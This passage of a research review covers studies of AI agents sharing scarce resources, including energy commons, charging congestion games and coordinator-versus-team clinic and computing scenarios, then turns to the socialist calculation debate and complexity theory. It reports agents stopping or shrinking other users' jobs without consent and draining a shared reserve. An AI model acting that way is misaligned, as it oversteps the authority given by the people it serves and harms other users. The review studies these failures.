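Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a sharp limit to restraint in three other recent models. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each manage a household that has spare electricity by day and needs more at night. After using its own surplus, each household is still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, which makes 11 for the group. It can draw on a shared reserve that holds 60 kilowatt-hours and refills fastest when half full. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled.

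All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill by at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but drained it when it couldn't. In the harshest version, where it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, the reserve ran practically dry in 29 of 30 runs. The rules allowed households to cut their night-time use, and if each had cut it by less than 5%, they could have covered the shortfall of 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round, ignoring wear on the reserve.

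Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what households would do if they cared only about their own supply. Such households would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would drain it about as badly as the models did. At those rates, supply ten rounds ahead is worth about 60% and 35% as much as supply now. The models therefore behaved like impatient planners, though the researchers point out that a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior.

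The test was also harsh. The prompt told each agent to protect its own supply, and the agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had taken, though agents in GovSim could do both. All four agents in each run were also copies of one model, whereas in practice agents will often serve different users.

### Training, prompt or capability?

Most of these comparisons change the training along with the model, so the cleaner test is the one suggested in the first section, giving the same model more time to reason. Li and Shirado's experiments already gave two different answers, a steep drop for GPT-4o and a slight one for Claude. The other studies add these results:

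| Situation and measure | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution game with sanctions, tokens earned per round | o3-mini | 43.7 | 37.0 |
| Energy reserve, average gap below its healthiest level (0 is best) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Energy reserve, same measure | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Energy reserve, same measure | Grok 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
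| Fishery under fatal scarcity, runs with no starvation | Eight models together | 2.5% | 27.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens instead of 9.3. It still earned less than the 40 tokens that everyone would get if nobody contributed, probably because the agents spent so much on punishing one another. A designer who measured only contributions would have counted the extra reasoning as an improvement. The small change for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be due to chance.

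The fishery result is the best evidence that reasoning helps, but "no starvation" makes it sound better than it was. In all 11 successful runs, the agents avoided starvation by expelling members, which the measure doesn't count as a failure. On average, fewer than one of the five agents was still fishing after 12 months (0.82, up from 0.45). Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start, without extra reasoning, also produced 11 successes, and all five agents survived in ten of them.

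More reasoning seems to help cooperation when the obstacle is working out a plan, and to hurt it when the selfish choice is easy to calculate and the prompt includes nothing to discourage it.

Training probably explains more of the differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 played the same single-round game with the same instructions and no extended reasoning, and Claude contributed 99 times while DeepSeek contributed 23 times. This fits the earlier finding that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes a model's first answer generous, while reasoning methods were developed from programs built to win games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. They did not test this explanation, and Claude's results show that a model can reason and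 still be generous.

Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Rehm found that when resources were fatally scarce, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time if the prompt included a sentence about their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time if it included one about self-interest. That gap is wider than the one between Claude and DeepSeek. Five models that failed in a scenario about fish succeeded when it was about household rubbish, although the arithmetic was the same. As with simulated people, a result from a single prompt is weak evidence.

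None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The most striking failures came from o1 and o3, which are now old and whose successors were trained differently. If training and prompts matter as much as they seem to, o3's 17% is weak evidence of how a newer model would do at the same task. It does show that a model can be very good at its own work and still delay the work of other agents.

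## Many agents competing for limited capacity

A charging station or a wireless channel fails if too many agents try to use it at once, but it recovers by the next round, whereas overfishing does its damage over months. Agents that all reason alike are at a disadvantage here, because the group does well only if some of them use the resource and others stay away.

The classic version is the economist Brian Arthur's problem of a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people can't consult one another and must guess from past attendance how crowded it will be. Attendance averages close to the bar's capacity but varies widely.

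### Seven agents and two places

Suppose seven electric cars share two charging places, and a round is overloaded if more than two cars try to charge. A rota that gave each car two turns in every seven rounds would fill both places every time and never overload them. Cars without a rota could each try with probability 2/7, which also makes average demand two. The chance that exactly k cars try is then

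(number of ways to choose k cars from seven) × (2/7)^k × (5/7)^(7 − k)

This gives 9.5% for no cars, 26.6% for one and 31.9% for two. The other 32% of rounds are overloaded.

Now suppose that all the cars use the same forecast. In half of the rounds it predicts a quiet station, and each car tries with probability 4/7. In the other half it predicts a busy one, and every car stays away. Average demand is still two, but overloads become more common and much larger:

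| How the cars decide | Overloaded rounds | Average number of cars too many, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Rota | 0% | 0 |
| Independently | 32% | 0.46 |
| From a shared forecast | 44% | 1.02 |
| All seven always do the same thing | 29% | 1.43 |

If every pair of the seven cars has a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + 6ρ times what it would be for independent cars. The shared forecast produces a correlation of 0.4, so the variance is 3.4 times as large. Higher variance usually means more overloaded rounds. The exception is the last row, where cars that always make the same choice cause slightly fewer overloads than independent cars, but each overload involves all seven, which is the worst case.

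### Five levels of sophistication

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran this kind of game with seven small language models and between one and six places. If there is room for everyone who tries, they each score +1 and those who stay out score −1. If too many try, the scores are reversed.

The agents know neither the capacity, C, nor the number of agents, N. Each language model receives recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. Outside code then adds up the probabilities that the model gives to numbers no larger than C. The total, f, is the model's forecast that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition, p, between 0 and 1, and it tries to use the resource with probability

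p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

An agent with a high p follows its forecast and one with a low p does the opposite. If f is 0.8, an agent with p = 0.9 tries 74% of the time and one with p = 0.1 tries 26% of the time.

Johnson compared five populations:

| Level | Agents | Do they adjust p as they play? | Do they form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different models | No | No |
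| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

Level 1 had the fewest overloads and Level 2 the most when places were scarce, but Levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, almost none, when places were plentiful. The curves for all five levels cross where there are about half as many places as agents (C/N = 0.5). Johnson found the same crossover between Levels 4 and 5 with 11 and 15 agents.

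The seven Level 5 agents usually split into two opposing "tribes" of three, with one agent in neither. Johnson argues that this limits the damage when places are scarce, because three agents moving together cause smaller swings than seven. When places are plentiful, the tribes make the swings larger than they need to be. With 15 agents, forming tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67.

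### What the crossover measures

The paper's title is misleading because "intelligence" here means diversity, learning and grouping, and none of the five levels uses a more intelligent model than the others. The models are GPT-2 and others of its size, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for cars and medical devices that must run them without an internet connection. That is a fair reason to study them, but the results still aren't evidence about capability.

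Level 1 also has an advantage that the title doesn't mention. Its agents choose at random, each trying with probability C/N, so Johnson has already set their average demand equal to the capacity. The other agents' forecasts depend on C through the outside code, but nothing sets their average demand equal to it.

In Levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. If all the models made the same forecast, the average agent would therefore try exactly half of the time, whatever the forecast was. A population of fair coins would do the same, and it is easy to compare with the tuned coins of Level 1:

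| Places for seven agents | Overloads, coins tuned to C/7 | Overloads, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, where Johnson's curves also cross, although neither population learns or reasons. The results are also close with one place, which Johnson's Level 5 agents overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Much of the crossover probably comes from comparing agents that know the capacity with agents that don't, though this doesn't explain every curve, since Level 3 agents all follow their forecasts.

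The low overload rates when places are plentiful are also less impressive than they look. Johnson reports that demand in Level 5 stayed at around three or four even when there was room for more. With six places, such a group rarely overloads the resource because it leaves two or three empty.

Johnson adds that some individuals "profit significantly" from scarcity. When the resource had one place, the Level 5 followers won 84.2% of the time. But there was room in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least nine-tenths of those wins came from staying out while others overloaded the resource, and a car that stays out doesn't get charged.

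Johnson advises a city with seven cars and two charging stations to install identical cheap software. The software would have to be set to the right probability, 2/7. A city with that information could instead set up a rota and have no overloads.

### Larger models in the same game

To show that the problem isn't limited to small models, Johnson cites a companion study with commercial ones. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 experiments with three or four agents, and this time told them the capacity and the number of players. These are the results for four agents and two places:

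| Agents | Overloaded rounds |
|---|---|
| Fair coins | 31.25% |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku | 53.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size was not the only difference between the runs, so the result supports the title less directly than it appears to. The agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied, and the study gives no confidence intervals. Each personality was only a sentence or two in the prompt, but it could matter more than size. When three large-model agents competed for one place, they overloaded it in 25% of rounds if all were "risk-averse" and in 89% if all were "optimists".

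Four agents acting independently would produce the overload rates Mori and Johnson report if the larger models tried in about 74% of rounds and the smaller ones in about 64%. The overloads therefore don't have to come from similar reasoning making agents move together, which is Mori and Johnson's explanation. In the personality experiments, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, so the optimists' problem was probably that they tried too often.

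Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model experiments with four players belong to a category whose average is 20.6%.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used a cleaner design, giving every agent the same prompt and varying only the mix of models. Eleven agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

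A simple model explains what they expected. Suppose weak agents choose one side 60% of the time, and strong agents detect this and choose the other side 80% of the time. On average, each weak agent then adds 0.2 to the first side's lead in numbers, and each strong agent subtracts 0.6. The two effects cancel when a quarter of the agents are strong. Above a quarter, the side that strong agents favor is, on average, the more crowded one.

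The results roughly fit this. A single strong agent had a small and uncertain advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than the weak agents. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, because few agents based their choices on it. This was a pilot with one pair of models, and it measured who won rather than how well the whole group did. Still, it suggests a better model can lose its value when everyone has it. The problem may also get worse as models become more capable, since *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that more capable LLM traders acted more alike in simulated financial markets.

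### One agent for everyone, or one each

People will often have their own agents, with different goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared three ways to serve several users who share a resource. A coordinator is one agent that serves all of them. In a silent team, each user has a separate agent and the agents can't message each other. In a peer-to-peer team, they can. The study used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

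- Researchers share a budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their fixes merged before a release deadline, but the machines that test them are too slow to handle every fix.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine patients to make room.
- Personal assistants arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has made a special request.

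For the two Claude models, the table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible outcome. The clinic figures are for scenarios where the facts about a patient are spread across several calls.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, peer-to-peer team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
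| Clinic | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Silent teams achieved only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) with the computing budget. One scenario shows why doing nothing works so badly there. Four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million and every job starts automatically. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours, before any job has finished. Somebody has to cancel a lot of the work, but no agent is responsible for doing so.

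As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents that did act often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

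The clinic provides the fullest comparison between models:

| Model | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
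| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

In one case where the facts were scattered across calls, a man who takes a blood thinner calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter later calls about her inhaler and mentions to another agent that he has started an antibiotic. The clinic's rules then require a test that day. With both GPT models, most of the team's disadvantage disappeared when one call contained all the facts.

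For 80% of the scattered patients who missed their deadline with Opus 5, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run, so missing information wasn't the main problem. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Messages didn't help. Opus 5's silent team, which could still leave notes on patients' records, succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for its peer-to-peer team in the same runs.

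The clinic results probably make the coordinator look better than it is, because Paliskara and colleagues screened the scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them.

### Fixes that worked

The remedy that worked depended on the setting. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than the coordinators' (84.3% and 74.2%), but the coordinators did not receive the new instructions and might have improved with them.

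In the computing-budget setting, adding a team lead helped teams of every size. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight. This comparison is also uneven, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the software setting, teams reached 97% when they had a lead, knew the release manager's priorities and immediately dropped the least important fix.

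A lead made no difference to the personal assistants, whose problem was timing. An agent could place the group's order while it still had an unread message about another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a platform rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the cases succeeded with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when they were rerun without it.

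### A team with one goal

The teams in *Worse Together* differ from the coordinator in two ways: they have more agents, and each agent serves a different person. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed the second difference by giving the whole team one goal. They compared a single programmer agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

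One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but it can't do both. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27. At $4,000 each, that costs at least $108,000, which exceeds the total budget of $100,000. The other task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, also forced a compromise.

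The programs written by teams usually gave up more safety. These are the differences from the single agent's safety score, in percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (the most capable) | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, and often nobody ran the finished program on real data. Agents that noticed that patients had been missed were less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which isn't statistically significant.

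The next table shows how many percentage points of safety each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across models. A safety lead is a programmer who is responsible for the whole system and is allowed to change any part of it. A safety document states the safety requirements, and the manager writes it before dividing up the work.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
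| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. It seems to matter that one particular agent has the job of ensuring safety and the authority to do it.

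These scores measure only safety, and a safer program also costs more or attracts fewer readers, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean greater overall welfare. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, which is reasonable for sepsis but still depends on the choice of measure.

### Capability, numbers or divided loyalties?

Capability is the least supported explanation for these failures. The most capable model in *Aligning AI Teams* had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. In *Worse Together*, teams of Opus 5 usually did better than teams of the weaker Sonnet 5, but the coordinators also improved and the gap remained. The clearest exception was the clinic with all the facts in one call, where Sonnet 5's team did better. A stronger model often improves a team's results without making the team as good as one agent.

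The number of agents matters even when they all want the same thing. The sepsis task shows this, as does the earlier finding that agents with a shared goal withheld help from one another. Dividing the work also divides the information and the responsibility. The drop in participation in larger teams suggests the same, though those teams also faced different scenarios.

No study has yet isolated the effect of having agents work for different users. A direct test would keep the agents and their information separate, and change only whether each agent works for its own user or for the group. Serving different users does not seem to have been the main obstacle in the software setting, because agents that still did so performed very well once they had an agreed order of priority. But these users were easy-going, and agents for users with more to lose might refuse to follow such an order.

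### What a single coordinator costs

A coordinator can read everything that its users would otherwise tell only their own agents. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner, and one of them, Darius, has coeliac disease. If each colleague has their own assistant, only Darius's can open his health notes, and it can tell the others just what they need to know. A coordinator can open the notes on all four colleagues, including his health notes.

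A coordinator also concentrates power, as central planning does on a larger scale. If it is biased, mistaken or under an attacker's control, all its users suffer. Users it treats badly have no agent of their own to object. Separate agents could cancel one another's jobs or change one another's orders too, but each user still had one that could object. A team lead has some of the same power, since some versions told the other agents not to "relitigate" its decisions.

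Maximizing the group's total value can conflict with fairness between users. Paliskara and colleagues measured fairness with the Jain index, which squares the sum of the users' results and divides by the number of users times the sum of their squared results. For four users, the index is 1 if all do equally well, 0.5 if two get everything they want and two get nothing, and 0.25 if only one gets anything. When the budget is too small, the plan with the highest total value may well give some users nothing. The instructions for some leads described a zero allocation as "a normal, defensible outcome". Users who get nothing might disagree, and it was the researchers rather than the users who decided how much each job was worth.

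A coordinator also needs honest users. In the scenario with 288 million tokens of work, a researcher called Rosa volunteers that her experiment isn't scheduled yet and that Friday would be fine, which makes it easy to drop her jobs. Real researchers who knew how the coordinator worked might all claim that their jobs were urgent. Like the Borda rule, a coordinator that ranks people by what they say rewards those who exaggerate.

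Platform rules can avoid some of these drawbacks. Under the rule that agents must read their messages before ordering, Darius's notes stayed with his own assistant and no agent gained new power over the others.

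## Whether more computing power makes a society easier to plan

A coordinator that shares out a clinic's appointments is a small-scale planner. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing about whether a planner could run a whole country's economy. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan rationally. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and planners can't tell which uses are wasteful. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. They would start with any prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand.

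This exchange became known as the socialist calculation debate, an early version of the worry that a society can be too complex for anyone to optimise.

### What Hayek and Lange disagreed about

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that such schemes assume away the hard part, which is getting the relevant facts to the planner. A planner who had them all could work out the best use of resources by logic. But the facts are scattered among millions of people, and many concern a particular time and place, such as a machine idle this week or a ship about to leave half empty. A central office can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality.

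Prices avoid the problem because they convey very little information. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why.

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that his answer would now be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, and that the market was just a slow computing device from before electronics. In a less quoted passage, he conceded that some economic processes might involve too many commodities for any computer, and that planners would have to rely on the market for those.

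Lange's computer solves equations that somebody has already written down, but Hayek doubted that anybody could write them. More computing power helps much more with solving the equations than with writing them.

### Soviet planning in practice

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to find the best plan when output is proportional to inputs, a method now called linear programming. Suppose a workshop has 100 kg of cotton. Planners value a sheet, which uses 2 kg, at 10 and a towel, which uses 1 kg, at 4. The best plan is 50 sheets, worth 500. Another kilogram of cotton would add 5 to the total, so cotton's "shadow price" is 5. At that price, a sheet is worth exactly as much as its cotton and a towel is worth 1 less, so a manager who knows only the price won't make towels.

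*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) reviews the general theorem that no small change can improve a plan if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle one would make a profit. These prices don't determine how much a factory should make, because a sheet breaks even whether it is the first or the fiftieth. Planners therefore can't just publish the prices and leave the rest to the factories.

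Nobody ran the Soviet economy by optimal planning on computers. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, it would have cost over a trillion of today's dollars, and the authorities refused to pay. People who did build planning models struggled with their data. *Optimizing things in the USSR* repeats one researcher's complaint that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% modelling. Factories also had reasons to lie about what they could produce. The Soviet record is therefore decent evidence that information and incentives were obstacles, but it doesn't test whether optimal planning by computer would work.

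### How the work grows with the number of goods

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks whether modern computers could have done the job. For a linear plan with n quantities to choose and m constraints, the best guarantee he cites for the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the acceptable distance from the optimum. If constraints multiply as fast as goods, the work grows as n^3.5.

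The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose. The work grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 32 billion, so computing one plan would take 32 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

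Settling for a slightly worse plan hardly helps, because the allowed error, ε, appears only inside a logarithm. Calculating a plan to within one part in a hundred of the optimum is only three times faster than calculating one to within one part in a million.

The thousand-year estimate is now out of date. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that an exponent of about 2.4 is possible, although their method is mainly of theoretical interest. With that exponent, the same plan would take about six months. A data centre also has the computing power of many thousands of desktops, though it can't divide this kind of calculation perfectly. But the work still grows much faster than the number of goods.

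Real production also has fixed costs, which linear programming can't represent. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if it carries one passenger, so planners can't schedule half a flight. No general method finds the best plan quickly once plans include such all-or-nothing choices. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the theorems about market efficiency.

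### A plan that balances

"Good enough" could also mean a plan that is merely consistent, with enough steel for the cars and enough coal for the steel. Such a plan is far easier to make. The planner lists the final goods people need, works out the inputs for them, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Each round adds less than the one before.

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) analyses a simulated economy of 150 sectors in which each round is eventually about 0.55 times the size of the one before. After 23 rounds, the remainder is about a millionth of its original size. If the 12 billion goods each need 100 direct inputs, each round takes 1.2 trillion multiplications and all 23 take about 28 trillion, which a data centre could do in minutes. The work grows in proportion to the number of goods, as long as each good needs the same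 number of inputs. Finding a workable plan is therefore a very different problem from finding the best one, even before fixed costs are considered. But somebody still has to supply the list of needs and a correct recipe for every good.

In the same simulation, a planner of this kind beat two simulated markets. Its average welfare loss in the test worlds was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the better market. Fernández Salguero cautions against concluding much from this, because the planner used the table of inputs and the market's firms did not, about 41% of sectors in a typical world had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

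### Does AI answer Hayek?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can own and by letting the head office process much more of it. They give early examples from retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters later used live sales figures to decide what every branch would stock.

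Some of the knowledge at issue is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer some of it from experts' decisions and explain it to novices. Self-driving cars are also a problem for Hayek's side, because the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace.

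Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. More data on what people said they wanted would not have helped. A planner could also run product trials, but Morita went against the judgment of the rest of his company, and in a system with one planner, nobody else can try an idea the planner rejects.

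Economists who have studied AI planning since 2024 mostly side with Hayek. *Artificial intelligence and economic planning* (Gmeiner and Harper, 2024) concludes that AI planning still can't match the efficiency of prices. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that it never will, because AI can't replace entrepreneurs who set their own goals. It is risky to rule this out in principle. Martinelli's test is also very strict, since the plan must give each person in a town of 1,000 exactly the car they would have bought in a free market. Real markets have fixed costs and monopolies, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard.

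In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI could also decentralize decisions. A café franchise keeps its marketing and supply skills at headquarters, while much of the local work is already written down in a manual. If AI gives a café owner the skills that headquarters provides, the owner may not need the franchise.

The retail examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Walmart buys its goods at market prices and can judge a plan by its profit. A planner for a whole country has neither market prices nor profit as a guide, and has to decide how many towels are worth one sheet before the optimisation can start.

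### Which grows faster?

AI may give planners more to plan even as it makes them more capable. Firms with AI can design more products, revise their plans more often and find more ways to respond to a rule. *The complex economics of artificial intelligence* describes how AI helps organisations manage complexity while its deployment makes the economy more complex. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge a possible "red queen" race in which machines keep adding contingencies for other machines to account for.

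Their model shows what such a race would involve. A head office can handle K of its N local branches. Coordination multiplies the return on a branch manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that return the manager could get without head office. Central ownership is more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose α is 0.2 and there are 100 branches. If head office can handle 10 of them, λ has to exceed 12. If AI lets it handle all 100, λ only has to exceed 1.2. But if AI also raises the number of branches to 1,000, the threshold goes back to 12. In this model, the threshold depends on the ratio of the number of branches (N) to the number head office can handle (K), and more capable AI could raise both.

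The kind of task matters as well. This is how much more a planner could take on, in the same time, with 1,000 times the computing power:

| Task | How the work grows | Extra size it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a plan for a fixed list of needs | n | 1,000 times as many goods |
| Find the best linear plan | n^3.5 | 7 times as many goods |
| Try every combination of n yes/no choices | 2^n | 10 more choices |

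If the number of goods were the only difficulty, computing power would probably grow faster than the planning problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. Suppose a planner's computing power grew that fast, and the computing needed rose with the number of goods to the power of 3.5. Even then, the number of goods would have to grow by about 49% a year to keep up, which means over 50 times as many goods after ten years.

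AI could more plausibly make the economy harder to plan by speeding it up. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only from change. If AI-run firms revised their plans every minute instead of every week, a planner who wanted to keep up would need about 10,000 times as many plans. Strategic behaviour makes planning even harder, because the number of possible combinations of responses grows exponentially. But that was already true before AI, and societies coped without searching through the combinations. The counterclaim is therefore a strong objection to seeking the optimum but a much weaker one to seeking a decent result. None of these economists provides data on how fast AI increases planners' capacity compared with the difficulty of planning.

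### Two theorems about hard coordination

Computer scientists have proved that some coordination problems stay hard no matter how well the planner knows the rules of the situation. In 2000, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied teams whose members share a goal but see different things.

Two lifeguards work on separate beaches with no radio. Every hour, each sees whether their beach is quiet or busy, then decides whether to stay or move. A full plan must give an action for every sequence of observations a lifeguard might have made. Over three hours there are 14 such sequences (2 + 4 + 8), so each lifeguard has 2^14 = 16,384 possible plans, and there are 268 million pairs of plans. Over five hours there are about 2 × 10^37 pairs.

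Bernstein and colleagues proved that when each agent sees only part of the situation, deciding whether a joint plan can reach a given standard is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. If one controller could see the whole situation, finding the best plan would take only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of possible situations. So dividing information among agents can make planning much harder even when they all want the same thing, which is close to Hayek's point.

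The other theorem concerns agents with different goals. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. Finding one is like looking for the end of a path in a huge maze of one-way corridors. Each room has at most one entrance and one exit, and you start in a room with an exit but no entrance. The path can't loop, so it must end somewhere, but it may pass through exponentially many rooms first. PPAD is the class of problems with this structure. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this holds even for two players.

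The theorem is as much a problem for markets as for planners. If no computer can find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, there is little reason to expect traders to reach one by bargaining.

Like NP-hardness, both results concern the worst case, and for PPAD even the worst case is hard only if the class has no fast method. Ordinary problems may still be easy. Delivery firms, for example, route their vans every morning even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard. Worst cases matter more when somebody profits from creating them, as when a seller hides a bad loan in a complicated bundle.

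*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) goes further and proves that its formal version of Mises's calculation problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible economy. This result also does not rule out a program that works on the economy a planner actually has.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Some results about hard problems rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes/no variables can be set so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the condition specifies for it. The hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

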